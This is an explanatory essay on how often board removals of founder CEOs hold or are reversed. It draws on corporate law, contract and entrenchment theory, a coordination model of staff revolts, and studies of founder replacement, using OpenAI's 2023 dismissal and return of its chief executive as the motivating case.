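# When boards remove founder chief executives: how often the removal holds, and how OpenAI compares

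## What counts as a founder's removal, and as a removal that holds

A company's board of directors chooses, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. In young companies the chief executive is often also a founder, and sometimes the board forces that founder out. The best-known recent case comes from OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, but he had the job back five days later.

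The day after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) collected comparisons with Steve Jobs's exit from Apple in 1985. Jobs stayed away for twelve years, so anyone who relied on the comparison would have wrongly expected Altman to be gone for years. A single well-known case is a poor guide to what usually happens. It is better to count how many of the founders pushed out by boards came back, and how soon, though the result depends on which cases are included.

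### How a board dismisses a chief executive

Many American companies are Delaware corporations, and so is OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. It acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, if enough of them attend. Officers, including the chief executive, serve on terms set by the board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules). *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Stark and Giovannelli, 2018) quotes a typical bylaw that lets the board remove any officer at any time, "with or without cause". On a board of seven with everyone present, four votes are enough. The dismissed executive loses the job but keeps whatever the employment contract promises, such as severance pay.

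Shareholders ordinarily cannot do this themselves, even if they own most of the company. In the 2015 case that Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* describes, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers, because choosing officers is among a board's most important functions. Only the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, could hand that power to shareholders. (In a later case the same court hinted that it might accept a bylaw limiting the board's authority here.)

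In that later case, the court applied the rule to a founder, Philippe Buhannic of the venture-backed company TradingScreen. Acting with a family member and in the name of a majority of the common stock, he signed a document that purported to replace the chief executive and an independent director. As Stark and Giovannelli recount, the court held in January 2018 that the document had no effect. Only the board could replace the chief executive, and the shareholders' agreement reserved a board seat for whomever the board had put in that job. Filling the independent director's seat required the consent of investors who held a separate class of preferred stock.

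A founder who wants the job back by legal right has to change the board first. Directors of an ordinary stock company cannot remove a fellow director, as Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* explains, but holders of a majority of the votes can, without giving a reason. But if a company staggers its board, so that only a third or a half of the seats come up for election each year, shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. And if one class of shares elects a director, only that class can vote the director out without cause. Venture investors often negotiate seats of this kind, so a founder with most of the common stock may be unable to remove the directors who voted for the dismissal.

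OpenAI's directors were even harder to dislodge. Their power to dismiss Altman was ordinary, since Delaware's corporate law applies to nonprofits without shareholders in largely the same way as to companies (Foley & Lardner, 2024). But the board was unusually insulated because it answered to no shareholders. Microsoft could put billions of dollars into OpenAI and still not tell it what to do (Confino, 2023). The bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. Altman owned no equity. Judged by formal control alone (the legal right to appoint and dismiss), his removal looked about as secure as a removal can be, since neither he nor any investor had a vote that could undo it.

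### Shares with extra votes

At the other extreme, some founders are very hard for a board to remove. Insiders at their companies usually hold a class of shares with ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one. Suppose a founder owns 10 of every 100 shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. The founder then has 100 votes against 90 for the rest, or about 53% of the total. Under this arrangement, a founder with more than one-eleventh of the shares has a majority of the votes and can replace defiant directors.

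SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went further when it sold shares to the public in 2026. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to the plan in a letter to Musk and the board. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale. The shares with ten votes each, most of them his, also carried a separate right to elect 51% of the directors, and only their holders could remove him as chief executive or director. Musk is therefore the only person who can remove himself, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026).

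Dismissing a chief executive takes control of board seats, and founders can also hold most of the votes without choosing most of the board. When Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, filed to sell shares in October 2026, it proposed giving a single share with 50.1% of the votes to a company owned by its seven co-founders. But a separate trust elects the majority of Anthropic's board, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

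Whether extra votes for founders are good for other investors is an old dispute. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, side with the founders, arguing that a dominant owner monitors managers when scattered shareholders would not. For a count of removals, it matters more that boards seldom try to dismiss a founder who could dismiss them in return. The recorded removals therefore probably lean towards founders with weak formal control. Removals of such founders can be expected to hold, and it would be a mistake to assume the same rate for founders with a majority of the votes. Recorded removals may also be becoming less representative of founders generally. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than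 one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Removals, reversals and returns

A founder's *removal*, or ouster, is the loss of the top executive job because the board or the main investors required it. This includes both outright dismissal and *forced resignation*, a departure recorded as voluntary that followed pressure from directors or investors. The removal *holds* if the founder does not get the top job back within twelve months. A return to the job within that time is a *quick reversal*. A later return is a *delayed return*, and the original removal still counts as one that held. The test concerns only the top job, so a removal can hold even if the founder keeps a board seat, a large shareholding and a good deal of influence.

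Any dividing line is arbitrary to some degree, and a founder who came back in the thirteenth month would look much like one who came back in the eleventh. Still, there are reasons to put it near a year. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, note that interim chief executives often serve for less than a year. A founder who returns within twelve months has therefore usually displaced a caretaker, or a successor who had barely begun, and the original decision was still open to challenge. After several years the company has a different board and different problems, and hiring the founder is closer to a fresh appointment. Shareholders also normally elect directors once a year, so twelve months gives them one regular chance to change the board. (With a board staggered over three years they need two elections to replace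 a majority, and for those companies the line is a little tight.)

A thirty-day cutoff would still count Altman's removal as reversed, but it would count a removal as holding if the founder fought for several months and won. A fifteen-year cutoff would count Jobs's return to Apple and co-founder Jack Dorsey's return to Twitter as reversals. This would lower the share of removals that hold, even though boards got their way just as often at the time.

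Another drawback of a long cutoff is that recent cases take years to resolve. Even with a twelve-month cutoff, it is too early to know whether a removal from the summer of 2026 will hold, but a reversal can be counted the day it happens. A count that includes recent reversals must also include recent removals that are still standing, or the reversal rate will come out too high.

### Reference classes and base rates

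A *reference class* is the set of past cases compared with a new case to judge what was likely. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that ended in a given way. For example, if boards had removed 40 founders and 4 returned within a year (invented figures), the base rate of quick reversal would be 4 in 40, or 10%. Without further information, that would be a sensible first estimate of the forty-first founder's chance of returning within a year.

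Suppose that in 8 of the 40 cases most of the staff threatened to leave, and that 3 of those 8 founders came back. Suppose too that nonprofit boards carried out 5 of the 40 removals, and that none of those 5 founders returned. A nonprofit board then removes a forty-first founder, and most of the staff threaten to leave. The estimated chance of a quick reversal is 10% based on all 40 cases, 37.5% based on the cases where staff threatened to leave, and zero based on the removals by nonprofit boards. Each rate is correct for its class, and the founder belongs to all three classes.

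This is the *reference class problem*, which Hájek describes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* as the difficulty that an event's probability can change with how one classifies it. Philosophers had usually treated it as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in a series of cases, but Hájek argues that the main rival interpretations of probability face versions of it too. Altman's case raises the problem because it was at once a founder's removal, a dismissal by a nonprofit board, and a dismissal followed by a staff revolt.

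The narrowest class that fits contains the cases most like the new one, but narrow classes are small, so the rates they give are imprecise. With 4 reversals in 40 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3% to 24%. With 3 in 8, it runs from about 9% to 76%, and even 0 in 5 is compatible with a true rate of one in two. A class narrowed far enough would contain only OpenAI. More data would help only up to a point. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* defends using statistical tools to reduce the problem across many predictions at once, but concedes that they cannot solve it for an individual case.

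The rates conflict partly because they assume different knowledge. On the afternoon of Friday, November 17, it was public that OpenAI had a nonprofit board, but the letter in which nearly all of the staff threatened to leave didn't come until Monday. In the invented figures, a forecaster on Friday would put the chance of a revolt at 8 in 40, or 20%, and the chance of a reversal at 37.5% with a revolt and 1 in 32, about 3%, without one. The overall chance of a reversal is then 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.031, or about 10%. That estimate is right for Friday, but a forecaster who saw the revolt on Monday should raise it to 37.5%. The higher figure should be treated with caution, because a revolt that brings a founder back makes headlines, while one that fails may go unrecorded.

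### Deciding which cases belong

Resignations under pressure are the hardest to classify. Companies do not have to disclose why a chief executive left (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020, *Performance-induced CEO turnover*), and they may be least forthcoming when the board forced the departure. Researchers therefore use rules to classify departures. exechange's *Academic research* describes the common one, which the economist Robert Parrino published in 1997. A departure counts as forced if the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the chief executive was fired, was forced out or left over unspecified policy differences. Otherwise, it counts as forced if the executive was under 60 and the newspaper did not attribute the departure to death, poor health or another job, or if it reported a retirement that the company had announced less than six months ahead.

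Rules like this can classify the same departure differently. Gentry and colleagues sorted 4,141 departures from large American companies into eight categories and compared their results with three earlier datasets. The datasets differed on whether a departure was a dismissal in 10 to 25% of cases, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.43 to 0.62. One disputed case was that of Raymond Mason, the founder of the investment firm Legg Mason, who left in 2008, aged 71, to warm press coverage. One of the earlier datasets lists his exit as voluntary, but it took effect on the day it was announced, and he soon stepped down as chairman as well.

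Other methods suggest that many exits are ambiguous. A Stanford team scored 1,399 departures from 0 to 10 on how likely it was that the board had forced the executive out. According to Board Agenda's *Most CEO resignations may be terminations* (2022), 29% scored 8 or more, 23% scored 2 or less, and 48% fell in between. Jenter and Lewellen estimate, without classifying individual departures, that 38 to 55% would not have happened had the company performed well, about twice the share that earlier studies had classed as forced. Some executives leave struggling companies voluntarily, so not all of these departures were dismissals, but the estimate does suggest that the usual rules miss a fair number of dismissals.

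Gentry and colleagues classify a chief executive's departure to pursue a new venture as voluntary, and they note that founders often fall into this category. A founder whom the board forced out could be counted there after announcing a new company the same week. Gentry and colleagues also presume that a departure was voluntary unless they find good evidence otherwise. This presumption is reasonable and hard to avoid when counting founders' removals, but it leaves out the quiet ones. Those are probably the least likely to be reversed, so the reversal rate among the remaining cases will be somewhat too high. Another possible error would lower the rate, because a database of annual records may not show that a founder left if the absence lasted only a few days.

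Some founders who were pushed out were not chief executives. Lichtenberg and Ivanova call Jobs Apple's "co-CEO" in 1985 and note that people still dispute whether he quit or was fired. But John Sculley was the chief executive, and Jobs lost control of a division. Gentry and colleagues exclude division heads, and Apple in 1985 does not count as a removal under the definition above. The case is too prominent to ignore, though, so any rate should be given both with and without it. Including it adds one more removal that held for a year and no quick reversal.

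Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 but became its chief executive only in 2019. Defining a founder as someone who has led the company from the start would exclude him, and so the case that prompted the question. A broader definition, which counts any co-founder who is chief executive when the board acts, includes him. But it also includes other co-founders who took over from earlier leaders, and whose influence over staff and investors may come more from their years in charge than from having been there at the beginning.

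## What theory predicts about who wins after a removal

A board that dismisses a founder keeps control of the company's property, name and contracts, but it cannot make the founder's colleagues stay or investors keep investing. Economists have studied these limits mostly in research on how companies raise money and control their managers, and sociologists have an older theory of why people obey a particular leader. Little of this research is about dismissed founders who return, so the predictions here about reversals are inferences.

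### Why founders let investors replace them

Founders often agree in advance to the powers that boards later use to remove them. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, model a founder with a project but no money and a wealthy investor. No contract can cover every future event, so the two must settle who will decide when something unforeseen happens. The investor cares only about money, while the founder also cares about private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the company.

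*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) illustrates the conflict with a numerical example about closing a project down, and the same arithmetic applies to replacing its founder. Suppose the founder owns 10% of the company, an investor owns the rest, and the founder values staying in charge at $100. If keeping the founder costs the company $200, replacement is worthwhile overall. An investor with the power to decide will replace the founder, but a founder with that power will stay, losing $20 on the shares to keep something worth $100. If keeping the founder costs only $80, the founder should stay, but an investor with the power to decide will still make the replacement because it brings the investor a gain of $72.

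In that last situation the founder would pay up to $92 to keep the job ($100 less the $8 lost on the shares), and the investor would accept anything above $72. But the founder doesn't have the money, which is why the company needed an investor. The investor can much more easily pay the founder to leave. If the founder has the power to decide and staying costs the company $200, the founder will step aside for anything over $80, and the investor will pay up to $180. Removals by investors in control should therefore usually hold, including some that are bad for the company as a whole. A dismissed founder should have a much better chance of getting the job back with a rich backer.

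Founders accept this because they might otherwise get no funding, but they need not give up control in all circumstances. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that the first version of the model relied on differences of opinion. The founder kept control in situations where she was far more optimistic than the investor, and gave it up where they were closer to agreeing. Since they were likely to disagree most when the company's prospects were good, investors would take over mainly when things went badly. (The published result also needs an extra condition, as Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, pointed out.)

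Hellmann (1998) argues in *The Allocation of Control Rights in Venture Capital Contracts* that venture capitalists have little reason to look for better managers if the founder can block the appointment or demand a payment for allowing it. The right to fire the founder gives them a reason to search. Founders short of money may grant that right even if they stand to lose more personally than the company gains. If this is why boards have the power, they should tend to use it once they have found somebody better. Hellmann's account doesn't cover a board that dismisses a founder without a successor in mind, and such a removal lacks one of the main reasons to expect it to hold.

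Actual contracts give investors less than full control. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies, most of them from the late 1990s. The venture capitalists had a majority of the board seats in 25% of cases and the founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, and directors acceptable to both held the deciding votes. Investors at those companies need at least one neutral director's vote to dismiss a founder, and the removal may be reversed if that director changes sides. Some contracts give investors more seats if the company performs poorly, which raises the proportion of cases where they have a majority to 36%. Removals at failing companies should therefore be among the least likely to be reversed.

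### What a founder can withhold

Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014) observe in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management* that nobody can legally agree to be enslaved to a company in return for funding. Hart and Moore (1991) model what this means for lenders in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*. In the model, the founder can walk out at any time. The investor then takes over the company's assets but loses the founder's work, and the two can renegotiate. The investor ends up with half of what the company would earn under the founder, or everything the assets would earn without the founder, whichever is larger. The second amount can be what the assets would earn under a new manager, minus that manager's wages.

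In one of their examples, a company earns 10 a year for three years under its founder, or 30 in all. If the assets would earn only 4 a year without the founder, the investor settles for half of the 30, and the founder keeps 15. If they would earn 6 a year, or 18 in all, the investor won't take less than 18, and the founder's share drops to 12. If a replacement could earn the full 10 a year, the founder would have nothing to bargain with.

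Bargaining after a dismissal is much the same, except that the board has sent the founder away. As long as the company is worth more with the founder than without, both sides can gain from the founder's return. That gain shrinks as a successor learns the job and customers get used to the change, so a founder who wins for this reason is likely to win early.

The model is hard to apply here, though, because Hart and Moore assume that everyone can foresee everything, and the parties then choose contracts under which no one gains by walking out. A board with the same foresight would not dismiss a founder it would have to take back. A reversal therefore suggests that someone misjudged something, such as how well the company could manage without the founder or what the staff would do. Facts the directors already knew may be poor predictors of reversal, because the directors presumably took them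 into account.

A founder's shortage of money can also prevent a sensible deal. In another of their examples, a project would earn 28 with the founder and 16 without. The founder can credibly promise the investor only 15, because promising more would give the founder a reason to walk out again before the last payment. The investor therefore goes ahead without the founder and takes the 16, although keeping the founder would have earned 12 more in total. One unit of cash from the founder's savings would have been enough to match the 16.

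The founder in this model can earn nothing elsewhere. A founder with a good *outside option*, meaning something valuable to leave for, should get better terms for returning but has less reason to return. Investors write contracts to discourage founders from walking out, which weakens the founder's bargaining position before any dispute begins. About 41% of the financings that Kaplan and Stromberg studied let the company take back some of the founder's shares, or buy them cheaply, if the founder left early. About 70% barred the founder from working for a competitor for some time.

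### Founders who are costly to replace

A chief executive can deliberately make dismissal more expensive. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, model a manager who invests the company's money in projects that he or she runs better than anyone else. In an invented example, a business earns $120 million under its chief executive and would earn $100 million under the best available successor. The chief executive then spends $130 million on an expansion that doubles both figures. Shareholders lose $10 million, because earnings rise by only $120 million. But a successor would now cost the company $40 million instead of $20 million, even though neither person has become more able. The board can't recover the $130 million, so it considers only the $40 million when deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive.

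Promises to staff can have the same effect. A chief executive may promise valuable employees later promotions or raises without putting anything in writing. If they trust the chief executive more than the company, a dismissal makes their prospects worse, and some will quit. Shleifer and Vishny cite Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, a friend, left.

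The same reasoning explains why a company's shares can jump when its chief executive dies suddenly, even if firing that person would have been a mistake. When the executive dies, the company inherits many of their relationships and no longer pays their salary, whereas a dismissed executive can take those relationships elsewhere.

On the day of the removal, a board could guarantee everyone's pay and share awards in a written contract, which binds the company whoever is in charge. This would remove one reason for employees to follow the founder, but it would do less to reassure those who fear that a successor will abandon their line of work.

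Shleifer and Vishny are describing managers who own little of the company. A founder with a large stake loses more money on wasteful projects and so has less reason to pursue them. They also admit that it would be extremely hard to show from data that executives choose projects to protect their jobs rather than because they like them. For predicting reversals, the motive matters less than the result, because losing a founder who became indispensable through honest work hurts the company just as much.

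In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) argue that a chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able the directors think the executive is compared with possible successors. The directors revise their estimate as results come in. A successful chief executive gains influence over the choice of new directors, so the board supervises less strictly.

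On this view, the dismissal of a successful founder is somewhat puzzling, because by then the founder should have allies on the board. It could still happen if the founder had little influence over the directors, or if the directors had learned something that outsiders did not know. If the directors keep that information to themselves, employees and investors will go on judging the founder by the company's results. They have grounds to change their minds if the board gives a specific reason that outsiders can check, but otherwise they have to take the board's word over the founder's good record.

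Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, warn that comparisons between boards can mislead, because companies choose their boards to suit their circumstances. Directors who owe their seats to the founder will probably vote for dismissal only on strong grounds, so their removals may hold more often than those by directors who were hostile all along.

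### Loyalty to a person

In *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished authority that belongs to an office from *charismatic authority*, which rests on followers' belief that a particular person has exceptional gifts. When a board replaces a founder, employees who obey the office will obey the successor, but those who follow the founder personally will keep following the founder.

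Weber also thought charisma was fragile. Leaders have to keep proving it through success, and they lose their followers if the success stops. A founder dismissed while the company is thriving should therefore keep many more followers than one dismissed after a collapse or a scandal.

Success may be what makes a chief executive seem charismatic. *Does CEO Charisma Matter?* (Agle, Nagarajan, Sonnenfeld and colleagues, 2006) studied 128 chief executives of large American companies. Senior managers rated their chief executive as more charismatic after good results, but high ratings did not predict good results later. The study did not look at what staff do after a dismissal, but it suggests that a charismatic founder will often just be a founder with a good record. Charisma and a good record would therefore be hard to tell apart in a small set of cases.

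Devotion and self-interest are hard to tell apart, since either can lead staff to threaten to leave. The difference should show when leaving means losing money. Devoted employees would leave without another job lined up, and even if the board guaranteed their pay, while employees worried about their shares would take the guarantee and stay. Loyalty to a founder should make employees want to follow, but whether they do depends on what they would give up and how many colleagues they expect to go with them.

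### Staff revolt as a coordination problem

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee values the job at 100 if everyone else stays. Each tenth of the staff that leaves lowers this value by 8, because the work suffers and the company's shares lose value. Leaving without another job is worth 30 if no one else leaves. Each tenth of the staff that also leaves adds 2, because the founder's next venture is more likely to succeed if many people join it. If *x* is the share of colleagues expected to leave, staying is worth 100 − 80*x* and leaving is worth 30 + 20*x*. The two are equal when *x* is 70%.

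Suppose another company offers everyone a job, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's staff in 2023, and the employee values that job at 80 however many colleagues also move. Staying and leaving are now equally valuable when 100 − 80*x* = 80, so *x* is 25%.

| Share of colleagues expected to leave | Value of staying | Value of leaving, no offer | Value of leaving, standing offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30 | 80 |
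| 25% | 80 | 35 | 80 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 70% | 44 | 44 | 80 |
| 100% | 20 | 50 | 80 |

Without the offer, an employee who expects half the staff to leave does better to stay, and a revolt needs 70% of the staff to start. With the offer, the same employee does better to leave. Everybody staying is still a stable outcome, because an employee gets 100 by staying with everyone else and 80 by leaving alone. But a rumour of far fewer departures is now enough to start a general exit.

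The offer has to be believable. If employees think there is only an even chance that the other company will honour it, leaving is worth the average of 80 and 30 + 20*x*, and the tipping point rises from 25% to 50%. Loyalty makes less difference with these numbers. If working with the founder again is worth an extra 10 to anyone who leaves, the tipping point without an offer falls from 70% to 60%. A capable successor helps the board by limiting the damage from each departure. If every tenth of the staff that leaves lowers the value of staying by 5 instead of 8, the tipping point with the offer rises from 25% to 40%. With the same successor and no offer, leaving never becomes the better choice.

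The other company's offer can help bring the founder back even if nobody accepts it. Employees who thought the company was fine before the dismissal would most like the founder back and everyone in place, an outcome they value at 100, compared with 80 for moving to the other company. They can threaten to leave to get that outcome, and the threat is credible once they expect more than a quarter of their colleagues to go, because each of them would then be better off leaving. A public letter helps to create this expectation, since employees give up far less by signing than by resigning, and each signature raises the number of departures that others expect.

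Employees differ in how many colleagues they need to see leave before they will, which makes revolts hard to predict. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One would riot alone, another would join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, only the first person riots. Similarly, one company might have a mass walkout while another with almost identical staff has a single resignation. A standing offer makes a revolt more likely, but it doesn't determine whether one will happen.

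### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most over the founder's votes. If formal control determines who wins, a founder with a majority of the votes should be able to replace the directors and return. But Hart's figures also show why investors might pay such a founder to leave, so voting control could instead lead to a generous settlement and a removal that holds. In Hart and Moore's theory, a founder without votes can still return if the company is worth little without the founder's work, and the same is true in the staff example.

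The theories also differ on how the founder's record affects the outcome. Hermalin and Weisbach's model and Weber's account both predict that founders are more likely to win if they have recently done well. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the advantage goes to founders the company depends on, some of whom will have served shareholders badly.

Most of the economic models also assume that the people who decide want money. The directors of a nonprofit might accept a large financial loss for the sake of their mission, which should make them harder to pressure into reversing a removal. They would still have to worry about a walkout if they needed the staff to carry out the mission.

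The main funder can put pressure on a board without holding a seat, because companies often depend on money that has not arrived yet. In almost 15% of the financings Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors paid only part of the promised sum at the start and made the rest depend on later results or actions. If the main funder pushed for the removal, the founder has lost the backer most likely to help reverse it.

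Together the theories suggest five conditions to check in actual cases:

- A removal should hold more often if the board has a permanent successor ready on the day, and less often if it appoints a caretaker.
- It should hold more often if the board gives a specific reason that staff and investors can check.
- It should hold more often if the main funder supports it or stays neutral, and a quick reversal is more likely if the funder backs the founder.
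- A quick reversal is more likely if the staff have a believable job offer that is open to all of them.
- If a founder with a majority of the votes loses the job anyway, the theories conflict, with one line of reasoning pointing to a return and another to a large payment and a removal that holds.

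## Large samples of founders replaced and founders who return

Startup founders often lose the top job within a few years, and the board usually starts the process. In *When Founders are Replaced*, a talk at Stanford, Wasserman (2012) reported that half of the founders in his data were no longer chief executive a little more than four years after starting the company. The board, not the founder, had raised the matter in 73% of those cases, so boards had initiated the replacement of about 37 of every 100 founders by then. Among startups that had raised three rounds of outside money, 52% had replaced the founder.

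Wasserman's earlier paper, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), examines what triggers a replacement, using event-history analysis of 202 internet startups. This method estimates the chance that a founder still in the job at a given moment will lose it in the next short period, given what has happened at the company so far. The analysis includes founders who were still in charge when the study ended, for as long as they were observed. Finishing the product and raising a round of money from outside investors both sharply increased the chance of replacement.

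Both events are successes, which is a little surprising because the contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg examined sometimes gave investors more board seats when a company did badly, so one would expect removals to follow failures. But each funding round can bring new investors onto the board, and a company with a finished product has to start selling it, which may call for a different manager. The order of events doesn't prove that funding causes replacement, though. Investors may put in money only on condition that a new chief executive takes over, in which case the funding and the replacement are parts of one decision.

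Wasserman points out that a failing founder can often see why the board wants a change, while one who has just finished the product and won over investors is the least likely to accept it. Boards must therefore quite often face founders who have a good recent record and strong reasons to resist. A good record can't be enough by itself to win the job back, because if it were, far fewer founders would be out of the job after four years.

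These rates apply to an unusual kind of company. Thompson and Chen (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, report that about one in 200 businesses started in the United States in 2008 received venture capital (3,276 of 626,771). They cite a 2002 study of 173 high-tech startups in Silicon Valley by Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri as evidence that venture-backed companies replace their founders at markedly higher rates than companies without powerful outside investors. Hellmann and Puri argued that venture capitalists make a startup's management more professional. The difference in rates is consistent with that, but venture capitalists also pick startups that are likely to grow fast, and some of those would outgrow their founders whoever funded them.

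### Danish founders who stepped aside

Thompson and Chen's own data come from Denmark, where almost none of the startups had venture capital. Chen and Thompson (2012) give fuller results in a draft with the same title. They used national employment records to follow 4,172 businesses that single founders started in 1999 and 2000. Over the next few years, 533 of the founders (12.8%) handed management to someone else but kept ownership. About half of the businesses closed, and 6.5% changed owners.

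None of these 533 handovers is a removal as defined above, because the founders still owned the business and nobody could force them out. The Danish study instead shows how companies do after a founder steps aside voluntarily.

Chen and Thompson explain the handovers as mismatches between founder and business. In the baseline version of their model, output is the square root of the product of the founder's ability and the idea's quality, and a founder who runs the business gives up a wage equal to that ability. A founder with ability 1 and an idea of quality 16 produces 4 and clears 3. A hired manager with ability 4 would produce 8, leaving the owner 3.65 after a wage of 4 and a changeover cost of 0.35. Some able founders also gain by hiring a less able manager. A founder with ability 1.9 and an idea of quality 2 clears only 0.05, but would clear 0.15 by taking another job and hiring a manager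 with ability 0.5.

The model fits one of the findings well. Founders were most likely to hand over at the businesses with the lowest and the highest sales, and least likely at around the 25th percentile. It has less to offer on what happened next:

| | Founder replaced by 2002 | Founder kept |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 374 | 1,975 |
| Survived to 2004 | 35% | 74% |
| Survived to 2004, counting only those that had lasted through 2002 | 53% | 74% |
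| Survivors' average sales in 2004 (million kroner) | 7.6 | 4.9 |

Chen and Thompson report the 35% and 74% figures, but the two groups are not quite comparable. They excluded businesses that closed or changed hands by the end of 2002 if the founder had stayed, but included them if the founder had been replaced. Treating both groups alike, as in the third row, cuts the gap from 39 percentage points to 21. In a similar check, Chen and Thompson dropped 100 early failures and still found more failures among businesses that had replaced the founder, although for businesses in the middle half by initial sales, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

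The 55% advantage in sales is also hard to interpret. If replacing the founder is a gamble that many businesses don't survive, the survivors will look good even if the average business was worse off. When Chen and Thompson included the failed businesses, replacement was associated with worse results at every level of initial sales. They also acknowledge that founders may leave because they can see the business is closing, so the failure may have caused the departure.

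### Cause and selection in venture-backed startups

Most venture-backed startups fail. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) cites a sample of more than 22,000, of which 75% ended up worth nothing and 0.39% reached an exit worth $500 million or more. Startups that replace their founders do worse on average than those that keep them, but this may be because boards replace founders mainly at startups already in trouble.

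To avoid this problem, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. The more strictly a state enforces these agreements, the harder it is for experienced executives to change jobs and for boards to find a successor, whether the startup is strong or weak.

Suppose the law frees executives in one group of states, where 300 of 1,000 startups replace their founders and 110 of the 1,000 succeed. In the other states, 200 of 1,000 startups replace their founders and 100 of the 1,000 succeed. Making managers easier to hire produces 100 extra replacements and 10 extra successes, so each extra replacement raises the chance of success by about ten percentage points. This can be true even if startups that replace their founders do worse than the others in each group. In Ewens and Marx's study,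 the simple comparison made replacement look harmful, but the comparison using the law changes suggested that it improved performance.

The method assumes that the laws affect startups only through the replacement of founders. This is doubtful, because the same laws also determine whether a startup can hire a rival's engineers and whether rivals can hire its own. If looser rules help startups in other ways, the estimate overstates the benefit of replacing founders. The estimate is some of the best evidence that boards can improve a company by replacing its founder, but it applies only to replacements that happened because a successor became available, so it doesn't cover a board that dismisses a founder without a successor ready.

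Conti and Graham, in *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup CEO Replacement and Performance*, used matching instead, comparing startups that had prominent investors with similar startups that did not. Startups with prominent investors replaced their chief executives more often, especially when the company was young or weakly governed, and mostly chose outsiders who had run a startup before. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Prominent investors may, for example, be good at spotting startups that will soon need a new manager, and the data would not show that.

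By contrast, *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019), a British study, found that young companies suffered significantly when senior managers left for better opportunities created by a policy that supported businesses in certain areas. Those companies didn't choose the timing of the departures, whereas the boards in Ewens and Marx's study did, and could wait until they had found a successor. It is plausible that losing a key person hurts a company and that a well-chosen successor can more than make up for the loss.

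### When the founder dies

Researchers have also studied founders who died young, because their deaths are mostly unrelated to how the company was doing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, used US Census data and found that more employees left after a founder died. The effect was stronger among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. It was also stronger at older and larger startups, although one might expect a company to outgrow its founder as it adds managers and procedures.

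A board may therefore find it harder to keep staff at an established company than at a new one. But data on deaths cannot show how staff respond when the founder can still recruit them or return.

The same researchers also compared thousands of startups that lost a founder with very similar ones that did not. Those that had lost a founder were about 50% less likely to make major changes afterwards, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One of the researchers, Danny Kim, concluded that investors should not treat firing the founder as an automatic way to help a company. This conclusion seems to conflict with Ewens and Marx, but a board whose founder has just died could not choose the timing or recruit a successor first.

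### How long the successors last

Spencer Stuart's *From Founder-Led to Founder-Inspired* covers founders' successors at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American public companies. The founders had served for 21 years on average, and 45% stayed on as chair of the board, compared with 33% of other departing chief executives. Of the successors appointed between 2015 and 2022, 21% lost the job within two years, against 16% of all chief executives appointed in those years.

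Spencer Stuart recruits and advises chief executives, so it has a commercial interest in portraying these successions as difficult. It also doesn't give the number of successors. If there were 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 21% figure would run from about 14% to 30%, and the gap between 21% and 16% could easily be chance.

The figure puts a rough upper limit on returns. If 21% of the successors lost the job within two years, at most 21% of the founders can have displaced a successor in that time. The true share is probably much lower, because a board that replaces a successor can hire anybody. This limit doesn't cover founders who came back before the board had appointed a permanent successor. A successor is easier to replace when the founder is still around. *Second Time Is A Charm?*, a paper on rehired chief executives, argues that a board can dismiss a struggling successor at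 any time if the predecessor is available to take over.

### Chief executives who come back

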